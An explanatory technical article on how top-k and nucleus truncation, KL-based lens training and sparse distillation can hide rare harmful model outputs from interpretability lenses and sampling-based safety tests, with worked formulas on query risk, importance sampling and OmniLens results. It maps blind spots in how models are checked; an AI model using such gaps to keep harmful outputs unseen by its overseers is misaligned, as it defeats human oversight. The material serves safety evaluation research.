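# How truncating to likely tokens can hide rare harmful outputs from interpretability tools

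## What truncation removes, and how rare outputs are estimated

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, which form the model's output distribution for the next token. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so even absurd continuations get some probability, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. The program that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer, or completion, is finished. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

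Interpretability tools help researchers work out what a model computes internally, and safety tests check what it writes. Both often use only the few most likely tokens or a handful of sampled answers, rather than the full output distribution. The remaining outputs hardly matter for most purposes, but they can matter for safety because models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million turns up about a thousand times a day on average. A tool that drops improbable outputs could therefore miss something that is close to certain to happen across a deployment. There are few direct measurements of whether real tools miss such outputs, but the mathematics of what a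 cutoff removes is much better settled.

### Cutting off the tail

The likeliest tokens form the head of the distribution and all the others form the tail. Truncation drops the tail and, usually, rescales the head so that its probabilities again sum to one. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all such rules in one form:

P_trunc(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in the kept set A, and 0 otherwise

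Here Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. The rules differ only in how they choose A. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, so a given prompt yields practically the same answer every time. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first two and excludes the third. After rescaling, the remaining tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

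A nucleus cutoff can delete tokens that are not rare. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald". At a threshold of 0.95, that token alone is enough to reach the cutoff, so every other continuation is removed. The cutoff can delete a token with a probability of up to 1 − p, which is 5% here. By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues found that nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand words after "The".

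So whether a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 survives truncation depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Nucleus sampling (top-p) removes it where a few tokens dominate and may keep it where the distribution is flat. Top-k tends to do the opposite. If one token dominates, the rare token might rank tenth and survive a cutoff of 64, but in a flat distribution hundreds of tokens rank above it. Some products apply both rules, and a token this rare seldom survives both. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, for example, lists defaults of 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k.

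### KL divergence

To tell how well one distribution approximates another, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a model's own distribution P with the distribution Q that a lens produces. A lens decodes a model's intermediate activations, the numbers inside the network partway through its computation, into a distribution over the vocabulary.

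The factor P(v) in front of the logarithm weights each token by its probability, so rare tokens count very little. Suppose the model gives a harmful token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the lens gives it 1 in a million, and the two match on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The lens is wrong about that token by a factor of a hundred, but the divergence is only about 0.0004 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Now suppose the model gives two tokens 50% each and the lens gives them 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.02, more than fifty times as large, for an error that few people would worry about. Even without truncation, the KL divergence over the full vocabulary can therefore be low when the lens is badly wrong about the tail.

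Truncation makes matters worse, and *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) derives exactly how much it loses. Its training method merges the whole tail into a single symbol and compares the two distributions over the head plus that symbol. The result is lower than the true divergence by the tail's probability times the divergence inside the tail. If the tail holds 1% of the probability and the divergence inside it is 3 nats, the shortfall is 0.03 nats. That is acceptable for a good average fit, but not for finding a particular harmful token in the tail, because the missing term contains everything that distinguishes one tail token from another.

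KL divergence is also asymmetric. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to any token that P allows, so the divergence from a full distribution to its truncated version is always infinite, however little the cut removed. In the other direction, the divergence is log(1/Z), or about 0.05 when the head holds 95% of the probability.

### Where the cutoff sits

A cutoff can be applied at four points. One is the product's sampler, the program that picks the tokens users read, where developers truncate to improve text quality. A token that the sampler deletes cannot appear at that step, so this cutoff removes both the harm and the evidence of it. The protection depends on the setting, though, because truncation doesn't change the model's own probabilities. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page, which covers an earlier Google model, lists top-k as fixed at 64, but developers can set top-p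 anywhere from 0 to 1.

Truncation in an investigator's own tools changes what the investigator learns but not how the product behaves. Designers can save memory by training a lens on only the most likely tokens, but this changes the lens's training objective, and no display setting can recover the tail it never learned. A tool can also compute the full distribution correctly but display only ten tokens, which is easy to fix by displaying more.

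The number of answers a tester reads also acts as a cutoff, though not a sharp one. Any possible output could appear in a sample of five, but one with a probability far below one in five probably won't. Angell and colleagues observe that existing safety evaluations mostly vary the prompts and draw one or a few answers to each. A tester may also use different decoding settings from the product. If they test a model with greedy decoding but users get randomly sampled answers, they are examining a different distribution from the one in use.

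### Two ways for a completion to be rare

Suppose a model nearly always refuses a certain dangerous request with a reply that opens with "I", but with a probability of 1 in 10,000 it opens with "Sure" and then complies. The harmful completion is rare only because its first token is rare. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes "Sure", so the probability of the harmful completion drops from 1 in 10,000 to zero.

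Suppose a harmful completion needs no unlikely token. It requires twenty successive choices among ordinary words, and each time the word that leads towards the harmful text has a probability of one half. The completion's probability is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, which makes it about a hundred times rarer than the "Sure" answer. Yet neither a top-64 nor a 0.95 nucleus cutoff removes any of its tokens, because a token with a probability of one half always ranks near the top. Rescaling after truncation also makes the completion more likely. If the nucleus holds exactly 95% of the probability at each step, each of the twenty tokens rises from 0.5 to about 0.526, and the whole completion becomes 2.8 times likelier, at roughly 1 in 376,000.

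In this second case, greedy decoding produces the one-in-a-million completion every time if each of the twenty tokens is the most likely at its step, and never if even one is a runner-up. A display of the top ten tokens at each step would list every word of the harmful text but still give no hint of it, because the display covers one step at a time and only the combination is rare.

Real harmful answers also come in many wordings. An answer of 100 tokens at one half each has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and nobody will ever see that exact text twice. What matters to a user is the total over all the harmful completions that one prompt can produce. Angell and colleagues' name for this is query risk:

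query risk = Σ P(x | c) · h(x), summed over all completions x

Here c is the prompt, and h(x) is 1 if a judge (in practice usually another model) marks the completion x harmful and 0 if not. A query risk of 1 in 10,000 may be the sum of the probabilities of a huge number of harmful wordings, each negligible.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

Query risk holds the prompt fixed and lets the answer vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead vary the prompt. Their models always output the most likely token, and they estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt produces a given token. Truncating the output hides nothing in this setting, because the token is ranked first whenever a prompt produces it, but such prompts are rare and hard to find.

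Two imaginary models show why it pays to keep these apart. The first gives a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million whatever the prompt. The second is harmless on nearly all prompts, but one prompt in a million makes it misbehave every time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the chance of at least one bad answer to n queries with individual risks p₁ to pₙ:

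aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For the first model and a million queries, this comes to 63%. The second model has the same 63% chance of at least one failure over a million randomly drawn prompts. But a tester who has the second model's bad prompt can find the failure with a single answer, even using greedy decoding. The first model has no such prompt, so the tester can expect to read about a million answers before finding a harmful one. Real models fall somewhere between the two, with a risk that varies from prompt to prompt. Jones and colleagues find that much of the total risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest individual risk.

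### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to measure a query risk p is to draw n completions and count the harmful fraction. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, a survey of methods that engineers use for things like the collapse of a bridge in an earthquake, give the variance of this estimate as p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √( (1 − p) / (n · p) )

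Absolute error is a poor measure of accuracy here. If the true probability p is one in a million, a useless estimate of zero is off by only one in a million. For this reason, both *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) use relative error. For plain sampling with a fixed number of samples, relative error grows without limit as p shrinks. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p samples, so a single prompt needs a million completions for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 100 million for a risk of one in a million.

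Often a tester sees no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After ten thousand clean answers, the failure rate could therefore still be nearly 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. If users send that prompt a million times, they could get up to about 300 harmful answers. Medical researchers use the same rule for trials in which no patient came to harm, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with a question about how thorough the detection methods were. Detection matters in model testing too, since an automatic judge that misses half of all harmful answers doubles the bound. The rule also requires independent samples, so ten thousand greedy answers to one prompt count as no more than one sample.

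Plain sampling is an unbiased estimator, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value, but any single estimate can be far off. If the true risk is one in a million and each run draws 1,000 samples, the estimate is zero in 99.9% of runs. Nearly all the other runs have one hit and give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high, so no run gives an estimate close to the true value. Wu and Hilton remark that a sample mean that is almost always zero cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

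### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around the shortage of hits by drawing from a different distribution, the proposal, under which the event is common, and then correcting for the switch. The derivation takes one line. Write P(x) for the probability of a completion under the model of interest and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and multiply and divide each term of the query risk by Q(x):

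p = Σ P(x) · h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [ P(x) / Q(x) ] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over completions drawn from the proposal Q. A tester can estimate it by drawing n completions from Q and having the judge mark each one as harmful or harmless. Each harmful completion gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), each harmless one gets zero, and the estimate is the total divided by n. The weight is easy to get for language models because P(x) and Q(x) are both products of token probabilities that the two models already compute.

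Suppose one harmful wording has a true probability of 0.0001, and the proposal produces it with a probability of 0.2. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. The number of harmful samples has a standard deviation of about 9, so the relative error is about 9%. With plain sampling, 500 draws would produce no harmful samples 95% of the time, and matching the 9% error would take 1.25 million draws.

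The 2,500-fold saving is an idealized figure that assumes every harmful completion has the same weight. Among real completions the weights vary, sometimes widely, and a few large ones can make up most of the total. Angell and colleagues report savings of 10 to 20 times on real models, with 500 samples enough for risks of around 1 in 10,000. In theory, the best possible proposal would do far better than even the idealized case. It draws only harmful completions, in proportion to their true probabilities, so every weight equals p and a single sample gives the exact answer. But building that proposal requires already knowing p.

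The method requires the proposal's support, meaning the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, to include every harmful completion that the real model can produce. This is called the support condition. If the example also had a second harmful wording with a true probability of 0.0001, and the proposal never produced it, the true risk would be 0.0002. The samples would still contain about 100 hits in 500 draws, so the estimate would remain 0.0001, half the true risk. Increasing the sample to 50,000 draws would reduce the relative spread between runs to under 1%, but the estimate would still be close to 0.0001.

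Beck and Zuev work through an example of this from physics. They simulate a simple model of fluid convection under random forcing and estimate how often its path leaves a certain region. The inputs that cause an exit fall into two separate clusters that are roughly mirror images of each other. They ran each method 100 times and got the following results.

| Method | Average estimate | Relative spread between runs |
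|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.0034 | 17% |
| Proposal covering both clusters, centres picked at random | 0.0032 | 132% |
| Proposal covering both clusters, centres picked with care | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Proposal covering one cluster | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

Of the four methods, the one that misses half the event has the smallest spread between runs, so anyone who judged the methods by how well their runs agree would choose one that is wrong by a factor of nearly two.

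That last proposal technically satisfies the support condition, because it is a bell curve, which is nowhere exactly zero. But it is so thin around the other cluster that samples practically never land there. The same can happen with text. If the proposal produces the second harmful wording with a probability of one in a billion instead of never, the estimator is unbiased again. Yet only about one run of 500 samples in two million will contain the second wording, and in that run its weight of 100,000 raises the estimate to about 200, though a probability cannot exceed 1. All the other runs still estimate half the true probability.

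Angell and colleagues blend the original model into the proposal so that the proposal doesn't give any completion the model can produce zero probability. This guarantees the support condition, but it doesn't make a missing wording common. If half the completions in the example come from the original model, no weight can exceed 2, which rules out the absurd estimates, but the second wording still appears in only 2.5% of runs of 500 samples.

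Truncation can unintentionally break the support condition. If a tester samples from the proposal with a top-k or nucleus cutoff, every completion that needs a deleted token has a proposal probability of zero. The estimate then omits harmful answers that are rare because of a single token, unless the proposal makes that token likely enough to survive the cutoff. If the product itself truncates, P(x) must be the probability after truncation and rescaling, or the estimate won't describe the model as users encounter it.

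## Training a lens on the most likely tokens

Lenses are among the best-measured tools that cut off the tail, because researchers have trained the same lens with and without the cutoff and compared the results. The cutoff makes the lens noticeably worse in some layers of a model and hardly affects it in others. These comparisons don't measure how well any lens reproduces the probability of a particular rare token.

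### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output F to a running vector of numbers called the hidden state, h:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020 and needs no training, applies these two steps to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

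Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this shortcut often fails. In more than half the layers of two models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. On another model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased toward some tokens over others. When they averaged the lens's distribution and the model's own output distribution over many positions, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Between a small and a large model from one family, it was only 0.0068 bits.

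Their replacement, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a learned linear map called a translator:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them, while the model stays frozen, to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. The divergence is summed over the full vocabulary, so this stage involves no truncation. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

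Training the translators takes more memory and computation in larger models. If the hidden state has d entries, each translator has d² + d parameters, and training has to compute a logit for every vocabulary token at every position. Pettyjohn and colleagues built a system called OmniLens to reduce both the parameter count and the memory used for logits, and trained 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B. They shrink the translators by restricting A to the identity matrix plus a low-rank correction, which needs only 2dr + d parameters for a rank of r. To save memory when computing the loss, they compute logits for only part of the vocabulary.

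### Three training objectives

Let P be the model's final distribution at some position in the text, Q the lens's distribution at the same position, and H the head, which is the set of k tokens the model rates most likely. The tuned lens uses the full KL divergence from P to Q, which sums P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ) over every token v.

The top-k objective drops the tail from both distributions and rescales what remains:

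top-k = Σ P_H(v) · log( P_H(v) / Q_H(v) ), summed over v in H

P_H and Q_H are the two distributions after truncation and rescaling. This objective therefore compares only the relative probabilities of the head tokens. The formula includes neither the total probability of the tail nor how that probability is divided among the tail tokens.

Top-k+IS, where IS stands for importance sampling, computes the head's share of the full KL exactly and estimates the tail's share from m randomly drawn tail tokens t₁ to t_m:

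top-k+IS = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over v in H, + (1/m) · Σ [ P(tᵢ) / R(tᵢ) ] · log( P(tᵢ) / Q(tᵢ) ), summed over the m draws

The sampler draws tail tokens from a proposal distribution, R. By default, Pettyjohn and colleagues draw them in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so R(v) = P(v) / (1 − P_head), where P_head is the total probability of the head. Every draw then has the same weight, 1 − P_head.

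### Why the sampled tail gives an unbiased objective

The proof that top-k+IS equals the full KL on average takes two steps. The first is to compute the expected value of a single draw's term:

Σ R(v) · [ P(v) / R(v) ] · log( P(v) / Q(v) ) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), both summed over v outside H

R cancels in the expected value, as in any importance sampling estimate, leaving exactly the tail's share of the full KL. Averaging m draws doesn't change that expected value, and the head's share is computed without sampling, so the expected total is the full KL. This only requires the support condition to hold for the tail tokens.

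Training uses the gradient of the objective (its slope with respect to the lens's parameters), so the gradient estimate must also be unbiased. It is, because neither R nor the weights depend on the lens. For any given set of draws, the estimate of the objective is a finite sum of log Q terms with fixed weights, and differentiating it before averaging over draws gives the same result as differentiating afterwards. This would not automatically hold if the sampler drew from the lens's own distribution, because changing the lens would then also change which tokens are drawn.

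The proof also needs Q to be the lens's true distribution. If z_v is the lens's logit for token v, then

Q(v) = exp(z_v) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(z_u), summed over every token u

Computing even one sampled token's probability requires the normalizer Z, which depends on all the logits in the vocabulary. Pettyjohn and colleagues compute Z exactly. To save memory, they process the vocabulary in chunks and discard each chunk's logits after adding its contribution to a running total. Summing only over the head and the sampled tokens would take less computation, but it would make Z too small and the lens's probabilities too high.

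The normalizer matters for training too. With the default proposal, the slope of the objective with respect to a tail token's logit is

Q(v) − (1 − P_head) · (number of times the sampler drew v) / m

On average this equals Q(v) − P(v), the same slope as under the full KL. Training moves the logit against the slope, so the logit falls slightly, in proportion to Q(v), at each position where the sampler misses the token, and rises each time the sampler draws it. The two effects balance when the lens's probability matches the model's. If the normalizer covered only the selected tokens, training would not push the other tokens' logits down.

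Pettyjohn and colleagues checked the result numerically on a synthetic example with a vocabulary of 200 tokens. Averaged over 4,000 sets of draws, the top-k+IS gradient came within 0.2% of the exact full-KL gradient, while the top-k gradient was off by 63%. The 63% figure isn't an estimate of the error on a real model. A single training step with top-k+IS is also much noisier than an average over 4,000 sets of draws. The guarantee covers only the raw gradient. In practice, the training program clips large gradients and passes them to an optimizer, and both operations are nonlinear, so the updates to the lens can still be biased.

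### What truncation did to lenses on GPT-2

The main comparison uses GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which is small enough to train lenses on the full KL as a reference. For each objective, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained one rank-64 lens per layer for 1,000 steps. They scored every lens by its full KL from the model's output, regardless of its training objective. "Early layers" refers to the first four.

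| Objective | Tokens evaluated per position | Final-layer KL | Mean KL | Early-layer KL | Thousand tokens per second | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | 50,257 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 | 60.8 | 16.3 |
| Top-k | 256 | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Top-k | 512 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 1.631 | 54.6 | 4.8 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 | 28.9 | 5.0 |
| Top-k+IS | 256 + 256 | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 | 50.9 | 8.2 |
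| Top-k+IS | 512 + 512 | 0.067 | 0.649 | 1.073 | 49.8 | 8.5 |
| Pure sampling | 512 | 0.194 | 0.879 | 1.334 | 50.0 | 8.2 |
| Pure sampling | 1,024 | 0.656 | 1.309 | 1.693 | 47.5 | 8.4 |
| Pure sampling | 1,536 | 1.073 | 1.618 | 1.944 | 45.5 | 8.7 |

Top-k does best at the final layer and on memory, using less than a third as much as the full KL. But its lead at the final layer is uncertain. When Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds at a budget of 1,024 tokens, top-k stayed at about 0.046, while top-k+IS ranged from 0.045 to 0.067. Top-k is faster than the full KL only with a head of 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, it runs at less than half the full KL's speed.

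The order reverses in the early layers, where the gap is large and stable across seeds. With 512 tokens per position, top-k has an error of 1.631 nats, while top-k+IS has an error of 1.062 and nearly matches the full KL. Doubling top-k's head to 1,024 tokens closes less than half of the gap.

Truncation even disturbs the order of likely tokens. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared each lens's ranking of the top 100 tokens with that of a full-size tuned lens, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. In the early layers, the low-rank lens trained on the full KL scored 0.335 and top-k+IS scored 0.243. Top-k scored −0.077, so its ranking was almost unrelated to the full-size lens's ranking.

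A likely reason for the difference between layers is how the lens is initialized. Each translator starts as the identity, so an untrained lens is the same as a logit lens. Near the end of the network, the hidden state is already close to the final one, so the lens starts with a roughly correct tail that needs little correction. In the early layers, it starts with a bad tail, and the top-k objective doesn't directly correct it. Pettyjohn and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

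Top-k also loses its memory advantage over top-k+IS on a bigger model. On LLaMA-3-8B, with sequences of 1,024 tokens, peak memory was 22.3 GB for top-k, 21.1 GB for top-k+IS and 24.4 GB for the full KL. At 4,096 tokens, the full KL did not fit on a 40 GB graphics card, while the other two needed just over 32 GB each. Memory is therefore a reason to avoid the full KL on models of this size, but not to choose top-k over top-k+IS. Pettyjohn and colleagues use top-k+IS by default when they apply the lenses to tasks such as detecting prompt injections.

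Pure sampling is top-k+IS without the exact head, so every term in the loss comes from a random draw. Its gradient is also unbiased, but this evidently doesn't guarantee a good lens. Drawing more tokens should reduce the noise, yet final-layer error rose from 0.194 with 512 draws to 1.073 with 1,536, although only the number of draws had changed. In the 1,536-draw run, the training loss also rose, from 3.58 at step 500 to 4.09 at step 1,000. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe this as an instability of their fixed training recipe and don't claim that larger samples are harmful in general.

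### The earlier comparison in distillation

Lens training is a special case of knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy the output distribution of a larger one, the teacher. Distillation has the same storage problem. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving Llama 3's full distribution for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes, so developers often save only the teacher's top k probabilities.

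To measure how much truncation harms a student model, Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They varied how many tokens' teacher probabilities the student received, and whether those tokens were the most likely ones or a random sample from the teacher's distribution. They measured how well each student predicted text and its expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On one batch of data, they also measured the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from the full distribution.

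| Teacher probabilities used | Prediction loss | Calibration error | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% | 48° |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% | 30° |
| Random sample, about 12 distinct tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

A student with no teacher reached a loss of 2.81, so copying only the top 12 probabilities was worse than not distilling. The random sample also used 12 tokens, and it matched the full distribution. The result held at a larger scale, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 100 billion tokens of text. There the calibration error was 4.7% with the top 12 tokens and 0.2% with either the random sample or the full distribution.

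This sampling method is essentially the pure sampling that was unstable in the OmniLens runs. In distillation it worked with far fewer draws, and increasing the sample to about 57 distinct tokens did no harm. These results make it more likely that something in the OmniLens training recipe caused the instability, though nobody has traced the cause.

The top-k method in *Sparse Logit Sampling* also differs from the OmniLens version in a way that matters for rare tokens. It truncates the teacher but keeps the student's distribution over the full vocabulary. If t is the teacher's distribution and p the student's, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token j is

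T · p(j) − t(j) for a token in the head, and T · p(j) for a token in the tail

Here T is the total teacher probability of the head. The tail slope is always positive, so training pushes every tail token's probability towards zero and raises the probabilities of the head tokens to compensate. If the head holds 95% of the probability, a head token that the teacher rates at 0.38 ends up at 0.40. A student trained to the optimum of this loss would give a rare harmful token in the tail zero probability, even if the teacher gave it some. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) still uses this approach, truncating the teacher's distribution to save storage while computing the student's over the full vocabulary.

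Anshumann and colleagues also tried merging the tail into one extra "ghost token". With 50 head tokens, this reduced the calibration error to 0.4% but left the loss at 2.77, slightly worse than full distillation. The ghost token corrects the tail's total probability but not how that probability is divided among the tail tokens.

Low calibration error is weak evidence that a student's probabilities for rare tokens are accurate. The measure depends on how often confident predictions are right, so a student can score well even if its probability for a token that almost never appears is off by a factor of a thousand.

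### Where the tail's probability goes

The OmniLens version of top-k rescales both distributions. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) analyse this loss in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*. Adding the same constant to all the head logits changes the split of probability between head and tail, but the loss stays the same because the head's relative probabilities don't change. In their example with a vocabulary of twelve tokens, the student starts out identical to the teacher, with four tokens in the head and 20% of the probability in the tail. Lowering the four head logits by ln 6 raises the tail's share to 60%. The top-k loss stays at zero, while the full KL rises from zero to 0.335 nats.

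The tail can still move during training, because the model computes all the logits from a single hidden state, and a change that improves the head also affects the tail. Nothing in the top-k loss pulls the tail's total probability back. To measure this drift, Khanbayov and Kurban distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one with a head of 256 tokens. After 500 steps, the student's tail held 7.8% of the probability, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 2.2% for the teacher. Adding the ordinary next-token prediction loss, as most distillation recipes do, cut the gap between the two students to about a quarter of its size. The OmniLens objectives include no such term.

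The tail ended up with too much probability in that experiment, whereas a loss that truncates only the teacher leaves it with too little. The excess went mostly to common word fragments, such as "re" and "un", that ranked just below the cutoff. Nothing in these results suggests that it goes to dangerous words.

Khanbayov and Kurban's paper shows that if a teacher's hidden state has d entries, the relative probabilities of d + 1 tokens are generally enough to reconstruct its entire distribution, which they confirmed on seven models. A lens shares its unembedding with the model, so a lens that matched a large enough head perfectly would also get the tail right. GPT-2 Small's hidden state has 768 entries, so a head of 1,024 tokens is large enough. LLaMA-3-8B's has 4,096, but the OmniLens top-k lenses for that model use a head of only 512 tokens, about an eighth of what would be needed. Real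 lenses never match the head perfectly, as GPT-2's early layers show, but the comparison suggests that truncation leaves more of the tail undetermined on large models than it did in the 1,024-token runs on GPT-2.

Two other 2026 papers find the same weakness in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from text it wrote itself. Both use the reverse KL divergence, which weights errors by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, prove that under the rescaled top-k loss, each tail logit gets a slope of zero and the slopes of the head logits sum to zero. The student's tail probability rose during training in all three model pairs they tried with a 16-token head. Adding a single symbol for the tail raised one student's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 68.8% to 77.9%. They saw the problem mainly when the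 student was much weaker than the teacher and the head had at most 64 tokens. An early-layer lens resembles a weak student, which fits the OmniLens results, although the head in OmniLens is much larger.

Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, instead combine an exact head of 16 tokens with the one token the student sampled, which contributes a correction whenever it falls outside the head. This is the same idea as top-k+IS. Their method raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.1%, and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 24.8% to 28.9%. Both papers measure success by correct answers, so their results show that ignoring the tail can hurt ordinary performance, but they don't show whether the probabilities of rare tokens are accurate.

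Truncation is sometimes the better choice. A random estimate of the tail removes bias but adds noise, and with little data the noise can do more harm than the bias would. In a synthetic test in *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) found that the truncated gradient was more accurate up to a certain sample size and the unbiased one was more accurate beyond it. They recommend including the tail when the head is small and considering truncation when it is large. In some of Khanbayov and Kurban's runs, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens did slightly better than those trained on the full vocabulary. Published results on whether truncation hurts conflict, and Khanbayov and Kurban's one attempt to predict when it would hurt failed. They cite one study of models that use software tools in which truncation dropped tokens that decided the model's action, even though the head held 99.99%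 of the probability.

### How far unbiasedness helps with a rare token

None of these papers reports how accurately a trained lens reproduces the probability of a specific rare token. The formulas allow an estimate, but it is an inference, not an experimental result.

Suppose the model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.001 and the lens gives it 0.0000001, which is 10,000 times too low. That token's term in the full KL is 0.001 · ln(10,000), or about 0.009 nats. The net increase is about 0.008 nats, because the missing probability goes to other tokens and slightly reduces their terms. The final-layer KL of the full-size lens on GPT-2 varied between 0.039 and 0.049 across three training seeds, so an error of this size could occur at every position and still be hard to tell from random variation between training runs. If it occurred at one position in a thousand, it would add less than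 0.00001 nats to the average.

Overrating a rare token adds even less to the full KL. If the model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the lens gives it one in a thousand, the full KL rises by only about 0.001 nats, so a lens with an excellent average score could also raise false alarms.

Top-k+IS is unbiased, so it trains the lens toward the same target as the full KL, but the full KL gives rare tokens very little weight. A lens with unlimited capacity and training time would eventually match every probability, but a real lens has to fit more than 50,000 logits with a small translator. When it can't fit them all, minimizing the KL will favour a small improvement on common tokens over a large one on a rare token.

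Sampling also makes the training signal for rare tokens sparse. Suppose the tail holds 5% of the probability and the sampler draws 512 tail tokens per position. A token with a probability of one in a million makes up 0.00002 of the tail, so the sampler draws it about once every hundred positions. The GPT-2 training runs covered about 262 million positions, so this is plenty if the token has the same probability everywhere. But a harmful token may matter only in a particular kind of conversation. If such contexts make up one position in a million, a run contains about 262 of them, and the sampler would draw the token there fewer than three times. The OmniLens lenses are also trained on the Pile, a general collection of text in which conversations that matter for safety may be even rarer.

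Under top-k, a token outside the head provides no direct training signal. The probability the lens gives it depends on the lens's starting point and on side effects of fitting the head, so it may be too high or too low. With a head of 512 tokens, this can only happen to tokens that the model gives a probability of at most 1 in 513, because 512 other tokens are at least as likely. If a rare token is in the head, top-k does train the lens on it, but with little weight because its probability is low.

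Most of the fidelity measures in the OmniLens paper would not reveal these errors. Agreement on the top token, overlap in the top ten and rank correlation over the top 100 all exclude the tail. The paper also reports a correlation between log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary, which gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. Low-rank lenses trained on the full KL scored 0.984 on this measure at the final layer and 0.911 in the early layers. However, these scores compare them with a full-size lens, not with the model, and a correlation across 50,000 tokens can be high even when a few are badly wrong.

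Top-k+IS offers a partial remedy. The designer can choose which tokens the sampler favours, and Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest those for which the lens's predictions differ from the model's. A safety team could instead sample from a list of harmful tokens at every position. These tokens would then be drawn often, but the ratio P/R would reduce the weight of each draw to match, so they would count for no more in the loss than before. To make the lens accurate about them, the team would have to increase their weight in the loss, which would then no longer be an unbiased estimate of the full KL.

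## Detecting attacks and locating toxicity with truncated lenses

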